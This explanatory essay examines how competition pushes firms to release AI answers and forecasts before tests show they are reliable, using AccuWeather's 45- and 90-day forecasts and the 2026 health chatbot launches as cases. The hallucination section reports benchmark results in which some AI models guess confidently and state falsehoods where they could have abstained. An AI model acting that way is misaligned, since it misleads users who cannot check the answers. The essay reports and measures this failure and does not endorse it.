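# Competitive pressure to offer AI answers beyond their proven reliability

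## What it means to offer an answer beyond its proven reliability

A firm offers an answer beyond its proven reliability when it gives users the answer although no published test shows that answers of that kind are good enough for what people do with them. Weather apps, search engines, chatbots and legal databases all answer questions that their users cannot easily settle alone. Some of those answers come with a track record that anybody can check, while others reach the public before they are properly tested, if they ever are.

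Competition is one explanation of why firms do this. A firm that waits for the evidence may lose users to a rival that does not, so each launches earlier than it would without competition. Judging that explanation in a particular case requires knowing how good the answers were and whether rivals or better technology prompted the launch.

### Skill, calibration and abstention

Meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. WMO, the United Nations agency for weather and climate, treats accuracy as the agreement between forecast and truth, and skill as accuracy relative to a baseline, a reference forecast that took no expertise to make. The baseline may be random chance, persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology (the long-term average for the date, usually taken over 30 years according to the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*). Outside meteorology, the baseline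 is whatever easy alternative the user already has, such as an ordinary web search.

High accuracy can hide a lack of skill. ForecastWatch's *Brier Skill Score (BSS)* gives the example of an app that always shows a 0% chance of rain in a place where it rains one day in ten. The app is right 90% of the time but adds nothing. A common measure of skill is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error. If a forecast misses the temperature by 4 degrees on average and the historical average misses by 8, skill is 0.5. If both miss by 8, skill is zero, and a forecast that misses by 10 has negative skill. The Climate Prediction Center, a US government body, grades its seasonal outlooks on a different scale, where 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −50 is the worst possible. The minimum is −50 because the outlooks have three categories (above, near or below normal).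 A random guess is right a third of the time, so an outlook that is never right falls one third short of chance, which is half the distance from chance to perfection.

Demonstrated reliability is the accuracy that a published test shows on the task people use the product for. *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, from a Penn State meteorology course, reproduces one such record, the yearly errors of the US Weather Prediction Center's maximum temperature forecasts from 1972 to 2017. By the 2010s, the three-day forecast was off by roughly 3 to 3.5 degrees Fahrenheit on average and the seven-day forecast by 5 to 5.5. A record like this is evidence about the task it measured and little else. Good three-day forecasts are no evidence that thirty-day forecasts are accurate, and an AI model's score on exam questions is weak evidence of how reliable a medical chatbot built on that model is.

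Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on ten days and it rains on four of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration is separate from skill, because someone who gave the average frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated but have no skill.

Abstention means declining to answer for lack of confidence, as when an AI model, asked for the heating value of coal coke, replies that it is not certain of the figure. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, counts any refusal as abstention, including refusals to avoid harm, whereas *Know2Guess* (2026) treats policy refusals separately. The narrower usage fits better here, since a policy refusal does not show whether the system knew the answer. A designer can set a confidence threshold below which the system should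 abstain. The threshold guarantees very little unless the system's confidence is well calibrated, in which case a threshold of 80% means that every answer the user sees is at least 80% likely to be right.

A system that does not abstain when it should will often hallucinate, which means presenting as fact a false statement, or a citation that does not support the claim. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They put 6,000 expert-level questions to each model, without search tools, and told it that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. Their hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the answers that were not fully correct:

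$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{abstained}}$$

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a hallucination rate of 75%, because the rate is calculated only over the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. Across all 100 questions, 30% of its responses were false.

Models differ widely on this measure. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 surpassed it in factual accuracy. Evidently, a model can know a great deal and still guess when it does not know the answer.

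*KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models whose answers matched the facts equally often, on 38.8% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B abstained more and hallucinated on 30% of questions, while Gemma-2-9B hallucinated on 58.67%. But three other models in the same test declined to answer roughly half of the questions, and a product that did this would not keep many users.

### No skill, patchy skill and unmeasured skill

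People call a product unreliable in three quite different situations, and a good deal of argument about AI answers slides from one to another.

Sometimes testing shows that a kind of answer has almost no skill. Forecasts of specific daily high and low temperatures often lose all skill by day 9 or 10, according to Penn State, yet some apps and websites display them for weeks or even months ahead. A user would do at least as well with the average for the date. A vaguer forecast for the same period may still have skill, such as one saying that a stretch two or three weeks away favours warmer weather than normal.

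Unreliability is harder to see when skill varies from task to task. The Weather Prediction Center's temperature forecasts are accurate to within a few degrees for the next couple of days. Its forecasts of an inch or more of precipitation in 24 hours get only slightly more than half of the area right one day ahead, and less than half at two or three days. A person who has learned to trust the temperature forecasts may well extend that trust to the heavy rain forecasts, where an error can do far more damage. Language models are similarly uneven. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models across six subject domains, including health and law, came from three different laboratories, and that a high score for general intelligence did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a model is on the subject a given user cares about.

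An AI may also offer answers that depend on a skill nobody has measured. Product advice is a good example because it has no answer key, since several cars may suit the same family. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI program behind chatbots, counts advice as good if it meets the buyer's firm requirements, uses accurate product facts and makes a defensible trade-off among preferences. Checking this requires examining each stage of the advice, and the paper lists 19 ways it can fail. A model may correctly note that the family needs six seats and then recommend a car with five, or it may misread "SUV or minivan" as "SUV only". These errors need different fixes. Until someone makes these checks, the advice could be excellent or poor.

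An output without skill should be replaced by its baseline. A product with patchy skill needs warnings or abstention on the questions it handles poorly, and one whose skill has not been measured should be tested. Critics tend to conclude wrongly that a product does not work because nobody has shown that it does, while sellers tend to treat a good average wrongly as grounds for a promise about every question.

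### Why buyers may not notice

If users could see at once which answers were bad, a firm would gain little from launching too soon. Whether buyers can judge quality depends on the kind of good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set out the standard classification, which goes back to Phillip Nelson in 1970 and to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before purchase, and experience goods, such as wine, by using them. With credence goods, such as car repairs or medical treatments, buyers may be unable to judge the quality even afterwards. For example, a driver may know that a repaired car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

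A forecast of tomorrow's temperature is an experience good, since the user finds out tomorrow whether it was right. But an error is easier to notice than a lack of skill. To detect a lack of skill, a user would have to write down dozens of forecasts and compare them with the historical averages, which hardly anybody does. Answers about health or law are closer to credence goods, because the user may never learn whether they were right. The illness may pass by itself, or the flawed contract may never come to a dispute. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the credence-good label to language models because consumers who rely on them for expert knowledge cannot adequately evaluate their expertise.

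Dulleck and colleagues tested which market conditions keep sellers of credence goods honest. In their laboratory market, with 936 participants, each seller learned whether a buyer needed high or low quality and could then supply lower quality than the buyer needed. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four conditions: liability (the seller must supply sufficient quality), verifiability (the buyer can see which quality arrived), reputation and competition. Liability made a crucial difference, verifiability at best a minor one, and reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and maximised trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers frequently supplied insufficient quality. In earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, where buyers could judge quality after the purchase, reputation improved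 outcomes and competition improved them further. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) presents a theoretical model of a competitive market in which no equilibrium is free of fraud.

There are two good reasons to be cautious about applying all of these results to AI products. First, buyers in the laboratory knew only their own history with a seller, whereas a chatbot's worst mistakes can become news. Such public information may matter, since a field experiment that Erlei cites found that online ratings improved outcomes in a credence goods market. Second, sellers in these experiments knew what the buyer needed and chose whether to cheat, and Erlei's own experiment likewise gives every expert a diagnosis that is 100% accurate. An AI company often does not know which of its answers are wrong. Its failing, if it has one, is to launch without finding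 out, or to keep quiet about what it found, although according to the economic theory of voluntary disclosure, firms with good results have a reason to publish them. The buyer's difficulty is the same in both settings, and it may be worse if people mistake confidence for competence, a possibility examined in experiments on confident advisers.

### A launch game

A simple game shows how two firms could both launch a feature even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose they share 100 users. If one launches alone, it gets 70 users and the other keeps 30. If both launch or both hold back, each gets 50. A firm that launches also loses users, revenue or share value because its answers prove wrong. Let this reputational penalty be worth 10 users.

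| | Rival holds back | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm launches** | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| **Firm holds back** | 50 | 30 |

Launching yields a firm 60 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and 40 instead of 30 if the rival launches. Each firm therefore does better by launching whatever the other does, so both launch and get 40, though each would have gotten 50 if both had held back.

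If the penalty is *p*, launching against a rival that holds back is better when 70 − *p* is more than 50, and launching against a rival that launches is better when 50 − *p* is more than 30. Both conditions reduce to *p* < 20, where 20 is the number of users who switch when only one firm has the feature. Above 20, holding back is best whatever the rival does. The choice therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which can't be derived from the game and has to be estimated from evidence on what users, buyers and investors do after errors.

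The penalty for launching may also depend on whether the rival launches. Suppose that a firm that launches alone attracts all the criticism and loses 25, while two firms that both launch share the embarrassment and lose 10 each. A firm then does better to hold back if its rival holds back (50 against 45) and to launch if its rival has launched (40 against 30). Mutual restraint and mutual launch are both stable, and a single launch, even a mistaken one, can move the market from the first to the second.

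Models of AI development have a similar structure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of dilemmas for testing AI systems, includes one about two companies with rival platforms for managing infrastructure. Each company does worse if both rush than if both delay, and worse still if it alone waits, as in the table above. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han. In each round, a company gets 2.4 points for unsafe development and 1.0 for safe development if its rival is safe, or 2.0 and 0.6 if its rival is unsafe. The penalty for the unsafe choice comes only later, through accumulated risk. That delay seems realistic for AI answers too, and a penalty that arrives years afterwards will weigh less in a launch decision than its size would suggest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces the general idea to earlier models, including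 one from 2016 by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety.

None of these models shows that real firms behave this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the outcome, and that researchers have to establish the effect in each setting.

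### How to recognise competitive pressure

Close launch dates are only weak evidence of competitive pressure. The main alternative explanation is that a new technology reached all the firms at once. Companies that gain access to the same kind of language model in the same year may launch similar products within months of each other without considering their competitors. The evidence is stronger if a firm had the technology for some time without using it, then launched within weeks of a rival's announcement.

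Test results can help show whether competition influenced a launch. If only technical progress determined launch dates, each firm would launch when its own system reached an acceptable standard, and later entrants would test about as well as the leader had at its launch. A follower that launches with clearly worse results looks more like it lowered its standard because another firm had launched. But it might have done so because the leader's launch convinced it that customers want the feature and forgive its errors, not because it feared losing ground. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) similarly separates theories in which firms follow others they believe to be better informed from theories in which they imitate to keep up with rivals. Statements by insiders are the best evidence for telling these motives apart.

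Competition seems to have determined when OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that, according to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ordered staff to fast-track a chatbot in late 2022 after the company heard rumours in mid-November that Anthropic was working on one. One person recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks", and ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The timing fits their account, though the witnesses are anonymous and the account appeared more than three years after the events. Technology also played a role, since nobody ships a chatbot in two weeks unless most of it already exists.

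### The case for launching early

The Star's *Battle of the AI brands* (2026) reports that OpenAI has historically favoured quick, free public releases because it believes that feedback from many users improves its models and makes them safer. On this view, a long private test would delay the feedback the firm needs.

The other argument is unmet need. Erlei describes language models as giving near-universal access to expert knowledge in medicine, finance and law. For somebody who cannot afford a lawyer, an imperfect answer should be compared with no advice at all or an hour of searching the web, and it may be better than either. Unmet need also changes the launch game. If the feature attracts 30 people whom neither firm served before, and both firms launch with a penalty of 10, each ends at 65 − 10 = 55, compared with 50 if both had waited. With that penalty, both firms do better by launching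 than by waiting once the feature brings in more than 20 new users. Whether the users are also better off depends on skill.

Both arguments are strongest where errors are discovered. A weather service learns every day how wrong the previous day's forecast was, even if no user complains. A developer that relies on user feedback to find errors in its legal or medical chatbot will miss the ones users don't notice, and users often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

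## Daily weather forecasts 45 and 90 days ahead

AccuWeather, a private forecasting company in Pennsylvania, has published forecasts for individual days, first 45 and then 90 days ahead. Anyone can check a daily forecast once its date arrives, which should make it hard to sell forecasts without skill. Outsiders checked the 45-day product within months of its launch, and their results leave little doubt about its quality. It is harder to establish why the company launched it and whether rivals felt they had to respond.

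### From 25 days to 90

AccuWeather launched a 25-day forecast on 4 April 2012 (AccuWeather, 2012). It gave daily high and low temperatures, the chance and amount of precipitation, wind speed and cloud cover for 2.7 million places. The company claimed that no other source forecast as far ahead in such detail. MPR News' *A “25-Day” forecast?* quotes a sceptic at the Washington Post who looked up 28 April, more than three weeks away, and found a high of 64°F with 0.02 inches of rain. The sceptic could hardly vouch for such an exact rain figure even in a same-day forecast.

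AccuWeather extended its daily forecasts to 30 days in May 2013 (AccuWeather, 2013) and to 45 days on 5 August (AccuWeather, 2013). On 11 April 2016, it doubled the range to 90 days, still giving daily highs and lows, along with amounts of rain, snow and ice (AccuWeather, 2016). That week, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *90-day forecast!?* reported the forecast for Memorial Day, nearly seven weeks away: a high of 73°F, a low of 64°F and 0.75 inches of rain.

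### Did rivals follow?

AccuWeather says it offered a five-day forecast in the 1960s, when the National Weather Service (the US government's forecaster) forecast only two days ahead, and that it was later the first to offer seven-, ten- and fifteen-day forecasts.

Other providers also lengthened their forecasts, but much later and only to about two weeks, far short of 45 or 90 days. In 2007, when AccuWeather already published 15-day forecasts, the Weather Channel published 10-day ones, and the Weather Channel's app did not reach 15 days until October 2015 (MacRumors, 2015). The BBC introduced 14-day forecasts in early 2018, with hourly detail throughout. Satterfield (2018), in *The BBC's New 14 day Weather Forecasts Are Bollocks*, objected that even maximum temperature forecasts have little skill that far ahead. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, has since given all its users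 a 14-day forecast too.

Neither The Weather Channel nor the Met Office mentioned competitors in the reasons it gave. The Weather Channel told app users that "the science just got better", according to iClarified's *The Weather Channel App Gets Dynamic Home Screen*. The Met Office says that it had been able to produce longer forecasts for some time and was working out how best to present them. A firm that releases a capability it had held back may be reacting to a rival, but the Met Office cites user testing, and the timing does not contradict that explanation.

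The best testimony about competitive pressure predates the products in dispute. Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, from 2007, describes American television stations extending their forecasts to win viewers. By some estimates, two-thirds of them offered seven days or more. Anthony Socci of the American Meteorological Society blamed "endless rounds of one-upmanship" among stations and networks. People inside the business were also uneasy. Paul Deanno, chief meteorologist at a Miami station, described immense pressure from management to balance what was accurate against what was promotable. Raymond Ban, an executive vice-president at the Weather Channel, admitted that the industry was "pretending to know things that we don't know". He thought the industry was stuck and could get out only if all of it changed. This resembles the launch game, in which no firm gains by holding back alone,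 although Ban did not name competition as the cause.

Some of the pressure came from viewers. A Boston station cut its forecast from five days to four because its chief meteorologist found four easier to read and was more confident in them. Viewers called to ask where the fifth day had gone, and the station put it back.

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Silver asked why the Weather Channel and AccuWeather published 10- and 15-day forecasts that did worse than historical averages. A Weather Channel scientist replied that they did no real harm, and that even a forecast based purely on averages might interest customers. Silver thinks commercial forecasters profit from the perception of accuracy. His best evidence is that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it historically rained only about 5% of the time, because people resent an unexpected shower more than an unexpected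 dry day. The same scientist conceded that with an unbiased rain forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". This is a rare admission that commercial incentives change the numbers, but the incentive is fear of annoying customers rather than pressure from a rival's launch.

In Philadelphia Magazine's *AccuWeather Claims It Can Predict What the Weather Will Be*, Jon Porter, an AccuWeather vice-president, says that growing traffic on the 45-day pages prompted the 90-day forecast. Marketing Dive's *AccuWeather accommodates growing mobile, Web users via expanded forecasts* quotes the company's digital chief linking the 45-day forecast to its growing mobile audience. AccuWeather also boasts of going further than any other source, so it is plainly competing for attention, and competition probably helps to explain why it led. There is little evidence that its lead forced anyone to follow, and none for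 forecasts beyond 15 days.

### Why daily detail runs out

A computer model forecasts the weather by estimating the present state of the atmosphere and calculating forward in small steps. As The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Snow on March 6?* explains, that starting estimate is always imperfect, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors grow into large ones. If an error doubles every two days, it is 32 times its original size after ten days and about a thousand times after twenty, unless it has already grown as large as the weather's natural variation, at which point the forecast contains no information about that day. At the same doubling rate, halving the initial error through better satellites would extend the useful range of forecasts by just two days. Portside's *AccuWeather Issues 90-Day Forecasts and Meteorologists Are Not Amused* reports that this range has grown by only about three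 days in three decades, from seven days to ten.

Averages over weeks can be predicted further ahead than daily weather because they depend partly on things that change slowly, such as ocean temperatures, soil moisture and sea ice. A warm ocean can make a warm fortnight more likely without determining whether a particular day in it will be hot.

The skill score, which is one minus forecast error divided by baseline error, can show where a forecast's useful range ends. NECN, a New England television channel, published the figures needed to calculate it when announcing its own ten-day forecast. Its temperature forecasts for day 10 missed by an average of 5.5°F in summer and winter, while the baseline, the normal high and low for the date, missed by 7°F. Skill was therefore 1 − 5.5/7, or about 0.21. In spring and autumn, the error was 6°F and skill fell to about 0.14. These figures are the broadcaster's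 own and are on the generous side, but its ten-day claim is defensible because it is modest and states the baseline.

One might expect skill to sink to zero and stay there. In fact it can go well below zero, for a simple statistical reason. Suppose that the high temperature on some date typically differs from its average by 8°F. Somebody who always forecasts the average will have a typical error of 8°F. Now take a forecast whose ups and downs are just as large as the real ones but have no connection with them. Its own scatter adds to the weather's, and the typical error (the root mean square) becomes

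$$\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2} \approx 11.3$$

which gives a skill of about −0.41. More generally, if the correlation between these full-sized forecast swings and the real ones is *r*, the error is 8√(2(1 − *r*)), and the forecast beats the average only when *r* is above 0.5. A forecast may therefore contain real information and still be worse than a table of averages, because it is too bold.

Shrinking each predicted departure from the average in proportion to *r* keeps skill from falling below zero, if done correctly. It would also make a weather app's forecast for day 60 almost identical to the historical average for that date, so the forecast would have little appeal to users.

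### What the checks found

Jon Nese, a professor of meteorology at Penn State, had his students test AccuWeather's 45-day forecast in its first autumn. His account survives as ZestSync's *Students put AccuWeather long-range forecasts to the test*. On each of 93 days, from 2 September to 3 December 2013, the students collected AccuWeather's forecast highs for 15 American cities at every lead time from one to 45 days. They compared these forecasts, and the official 1981–2010 average for each date, with the highs later observed. Beyond 9 to 11 days ahead, depending on the city, AccuWeather's forecasts were less accurate than the average.

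At three days, 85% of AccuWeather's forecasts were within 5°F and only 2% were off by 11°F or more. At fifteen days, 32% were off by 11°F or more, compared with 22% of forecasts based on the historical average. The study covered only high temperatures in a single season, and Nese had once worked on air for AccuWeather's competitor, the Weather Channel. But the method is simple enough for anybody to repeat, and Nese collected the forecasts and observations independently as a check.

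The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Atmosphere's secrets safe* followed one 45-day AccuWeather forecast for one city, starting on 8 August 2013, and scored its first 40 days. On average temperature, the historical average beat AccuWeather by 20 days to 19, with one tie. The historical average won only two of the first 13 days but 18 of the last 27. AccuWeather had some impressive hits late on, including the exact high and low for 5 September, and some bad misses, such as a forecast of 80°F for a day that reached 94°F. The later result is weak evidence by itself, since the historical average would win at least 18 of 27 days about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good. It matters mainly because it agrees with the Penn State result.

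The largest check stops at nine days ahead. *Analysis of High Temperature Forecast Accuracy of Consumer Weather Forecasts from 2005-2016* (Rose and Floehr, 2017) used nearly 200 million forecasts from ten providers, including AccuWeather and the Weather Channel, at more than 750 American locations. Short-range forecasts improved a great deal. The typical error five days ahead fell from about 7°F to 5°F, nearly as good as a one-day forecast in 2005. Nine-day forecasts, plotted for two providers, had "only recently become slightly better" than predicting the historical average. Silver, using earlier data from Floehr, had reported that forecasts nine or more days ahead were a bit worse than that average, so the limit had moved only slightly. Rose and Floehr's baseline was also a little easier to beat than Nese's, because they used averages from 1971–2000 and the climate had warmed since.

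When the Weather Channel moved to 15-day forecasts in 2015, it told its users that the science had improved. It had, but at around that time a forecast for day nine was barely useful. The channel's owner, The Weather Company, now advertises its accuracy at two weeks. Its *Forecast Watch 2024 Report Key Findings* (2025) describes the company as nearly six times more likely to be the most accurate at a 14-day range. That compares it only with other providers, so it could rank first and still be less accurate than the historical average if its competitors were even worse.

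### AccuWeather's defence

Joel Myers, AccuWeather's founder, defended the 90-day forecast in a radio interview transcribed in KAXE's *AccuWeather Launches '90-Day Forecast' To Help You Plan Ahead* (2016). He said the forecast had to be statistically more accurate than past normals, which is the right test, and that it was. When the interviewer asked whether it came with a level of confidence, Myers said the company did not give a number. He would not use it to plan a ball game 88 days ahead "except in a general sense", but he said it would beat any other source for five days in Paris between the 83rd and 88th day.

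The Paris example is the stronger part of his case. None of the checks above scored five-day averages, and averages do keep some skill longer than single-day forecasts. Critics would have had much less to object to if AccuWeather had published the odds of a warmer or colder week, but it published a temperature and a rainfall amount for each date. It also recommended the forecast for the same uses that Myers disowned. The interviewer pointed out that the baseball game was AccuWeather's own example, and after the 45-day launch the company had suggested that a forecast of 85°F and sunshine for Labor Day would make an outdoor barbecue "fair game".

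Porter's defence was partly historical. He told Philadelphia Magazine that people had once criticised five-day and seven-day forecasts and had thought the public would never understand radar maps. That history is a fair reason not to dismiss a new product because experts laugh at it. But five-day forecasts won acceptance because public records showed them repeatedly beating the baseline, and AccuWeather does not publish its accuracy statistics. Myers's claim to beat the normals may rest on internal tests, but users cannot check it, and the outside tests of the 45-day version contradict it for daily highs.

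Porter also argued that users understand the difference between a three-day forecast and an extended one. Many may, but the magazine found no disclaimer on the page for an individual date, and the forecast for day 80 gave a temperature in the same form as the forecast for day 2. According to UGA Extension's *Five things only meteorologists know about weather reports*, such forecasts could once get a forecaster expelled from the American Meteorological Society, though its writer did not expect that to happen to AccuWeather.

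### "Equal chances"

The US Climate Prediction Center covers the same distant months differently. Its monthly and seasonal outlook maps show where the odds favour above-normal, near-normal or below-normal conditions. Where forecasters have no good reason to favour any of the three, they mark the area "equal chances", which gives each category a one-in-three chance. A hurried reader could mistake this label for a forecast of normal weather.

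The "equal chances" label is a form of abstention built into an official product. A farmer who sees it learns that the outlook adds nothing to the historical record and can plan from that record. The Center can use the label because it forecasts probabilities. An app that lists a high temperature for 4 July has to show a number, and even the long-term average will look like a prediction.

The Met Office's 14-day forecast gives hourly detail for the first ten days, using a new method that the Met Office believes will be reliable that far ahead. For days 11 to 14, it instead shows a range of possible temperatures, rainfall and wind, with a level of certainty, because the Met Office considers weather symbols less useful by then. This approach lets a provider extend its forecast without implying that the last day is as reliable as the first.

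### What AI has changed

Since August 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a competition called the AI Weather Quest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Teams submit forecasts before the outcome is known, and ECMWF publishes their scores against the historical baseline every week. More than 45 teams from over 20 countries took part in the first year, and the number of models that beat the baseline rose during that year. This suggests that competition over long-range forecasts need not reward boldness when someone scores the results.

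The most successful entry in the first season came from a group centred on Microsoft and MIT. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, which corrects the recurring errors of an existing weather model, either a physical simulation or an AI system. It sorts past weather for each place and time of year into five equally common bins, from coldest to warmest or driest to wettest, and turns the model's many simulations into a probability for each bin. One program learns from the model's past errors at that place and date to adjust those probabilities, and another blends them with recent weather and historical averages. The final forecast is the average of the two programs' results. *Forget the 10-Day Forecast* (Lapointe, 2026) reported the method's publication in *Nature* on 14 October 2026.

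The skill score for such forecasts compares the whole set of probabilities with the baseline, which gives every bin 20%. A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that leans towards warmth might give 15%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 30% from the coldest bin to the warmest. It would score about 0.29 if the week fell in the warmest bin and about −0.29 if it fell in the coldest. A long-run average of 0.06 comes from leaning the right way somewhat more often than the wrong way.

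Most of the scores are about that size. ECMWF's own AI system averaged 0.03 in 2025, and the correction doubled that. For rainfall in the autumn 2025 competition, the corrected forecasts scored 0.06 to 0.07, while the models from all six government forecasting centres in the comparison, including the American one, did worse than the historical average. Temperature is easier to forecast, and Guan and colleagues' best figures, for a hybrid model in 2024, are roughly 0.17 to 0.20. The gains from the correction are real, because the group beat 34 other teams on every variable and at both lead times, with forecasts made before the event. But Lapointe's report that the tool doubled the AI system's "accuracy" is misleading, because the system had very little skill to begin with.

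The method may still be valuable where a small shift in the odds could save money or lives. For floods since 2016, the correction raised skill by 76–92%, from starting values between 0.04 and 0.06. Kenya's meteorological office is trying the tool on monsoon forecasts. The flood test covered extreme rainfall across boxes 20 degrees of latitude and longitude on a side, so it offers little support for using the method to alert areas as small as a town rather than a whole region.

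None of this makes a daily forecast reliable at 45 or 90 days. Guan and colleagues predict averages or totals for a whole week, on a grid with points about 100 miles apart, and their scored forecasts end at day 32. They do not predict the high temperature or whether it will rain on a particular day. The best AI available in 2026 has improved the kind of long-range forecast that the Climate Prediction Center makes, but not the daily kind that AccuWeather makes.

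### Forecasts of world events

AI systems also answer questions about elections, wars and markets, but the best evidence of their accuracy covers only the near future. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI bots with people at predicting real events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with a gap of 20 points in spring 2025. The questions came from May to August 2026 and the results appeared at the start of December, so none of the forecasts can have been for events more than about seven months ahead.

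A chatbot will answer a question about 2035 just as readily, but it has no comparable record at that range. A forecast made now about 2035 can't be scored until then, when the system that made it will probably be long out of use. Testing a model on past events is quicker but can mislead, because its training text may contain the outcome. Silver makes the same point about earthquake researchers, who sometimes counted "predictions" that nobody could show had been published in advance.

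Earthquakes help show what can support a long-range forecast. Tehran had about fifteen earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 5.9 between 1960 and 2009, or about one every three years. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so one of 6.0 to 6.9 should strike Tehran roughly every thirty years. This forecast relies on base rates, like a forecast based on historical average weather, and gives no date. Researchers who tried to add a date have mostly failed. A paper sponsored by the US Geological Survey predicted with 95% confidence that an earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, between 1983 and 1993, but it came in 2004.

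An AI system that answers a question about 2035 with a base rate, and explains where the rate comes from, has some support for its answer. That support will often be weak for political events, which rarely have base rates as good as those for earthquakes. A confident prediction of who will govern a country that year, or of when a war will end, has no more demonstrated reliability than a forecast of three quarters of an inch of rain on a date seven weeks away. Developers could start building a record by logging such answers now beside a simple base-rate forecast and scoring both as the dates arrive, as ECMWF does every week.

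## Health chatbots and the loss of medical warnings

Health advice is much harder for users to check than a weather forecast. In early 2026, several of the largest AI companies launched products for health questions. They published very little about how often the answers were right, so most of the useful evidence comes from outside the companies.

### The launches of early 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about test results, prepare for appointments or compare insurance plans. OpenAI first offered access to a small group from a waiting list. It said that the product would support medical care without replacing it, and that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet according to the announcement, doctors had helped to shape "how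 urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Judging that urgency is triage, which can be the most important medical decision for a person with chest pain. AccuWeather's founder similarly disowned uses of the 90-day forecast that his company had advertised.

On accuracy, OpenAI named HealthBench, a test that scores answers against criteria written by doctors, but gave no scores. It did say that, over two years, more than 260 doctors had commented on the models' answers more than 600,000 times.

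Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare. Much of it was for hospitals and insurers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026), but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pushes into healthcare to help patients understand their medical records* (2026) reported that American subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans could also share their medical records and fitness data with the chatbot. The accuracy evidence was Anthropic's figure, cited in EMARKETER's *Anthropic debuts Claude for Healthcare as competition heats up*, that 85% of clinicians at Banner Health, a hospital system, reported working faster and more accurately. The figure reflects clinicians' impressions of their own work, so it doesn't show how well Claude explains a blood test to a patient.

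Amazon released an assistant called Health AI in the same months, and Microsoft announced Copilot Health on 12 March. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) described a product that combines data from over 50 wearable devices with records from more than 50,000 American hospitals and other providers. It too opened with a waiting list, and the announcement ended by saying that the product was no substitute for professional medical advice. Microsoft mentioned "impressive results in research environments" for a separate diagnostic system, but gave no accuracy figure for Copilot Health. It also cited a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that covers how a company manages its AI but does not certify that the AI's answers are correct.

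### A race or a coincidence?

Anthropic's launch came four days after OpenAI's, which is too little time to build a link to hospital records, so Anthropic must have started work before OpenAI's launch. It had launched a version of Claude for the life sciences the previous October. According to Kahn (2026), Anthropic timed its announcement to the JPMorgan Healthcare Conference, and the company's *The Briefing* (2026) invited senior executives to a livestream on 12 January. The press still described a race, and Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data*, wrote that Microsoft had joined its rivals in competing to become "the AI front door for consumer healthcare".

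OpenAI connected its chatbot to medical records through an outside supplier, b.well, while Anthropic and Microsoft both used another, HealthEx. Once a supplier can provide access to thousands of hospitals' records, any company with a good chatbot can add the feature, which may be enough to explain the similar launch dates.

Microsoft's motive was more openly competitive. The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft's new AI health tool can read your medical records* (2026) described the company as betting on healthcare to become more competitive in AI. That explains why Microsoft wanted the market, but it is no evidence that OpenAI's launch made Microsoft release the product any earlier. Google is a useful comparison. It had announced its own partnership with b.well in October 2025, yet by mid-March, Nolan noted, it had no dedicated health features in its Gemini chatbot. (It was already answering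 health questions at the top of its search results.)

The slow rollout of ChatGPT Health is also evidence against a rush. In January, OpenAI planned to open it to all users "in the coming weeks", but OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) did not announce the rollout to American adults until 23 July. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the tool had 40 million daily users within weeks of its release. That figure probably covers health questions in ChatGPT as a whole, since OpenAI described the early group as limited.

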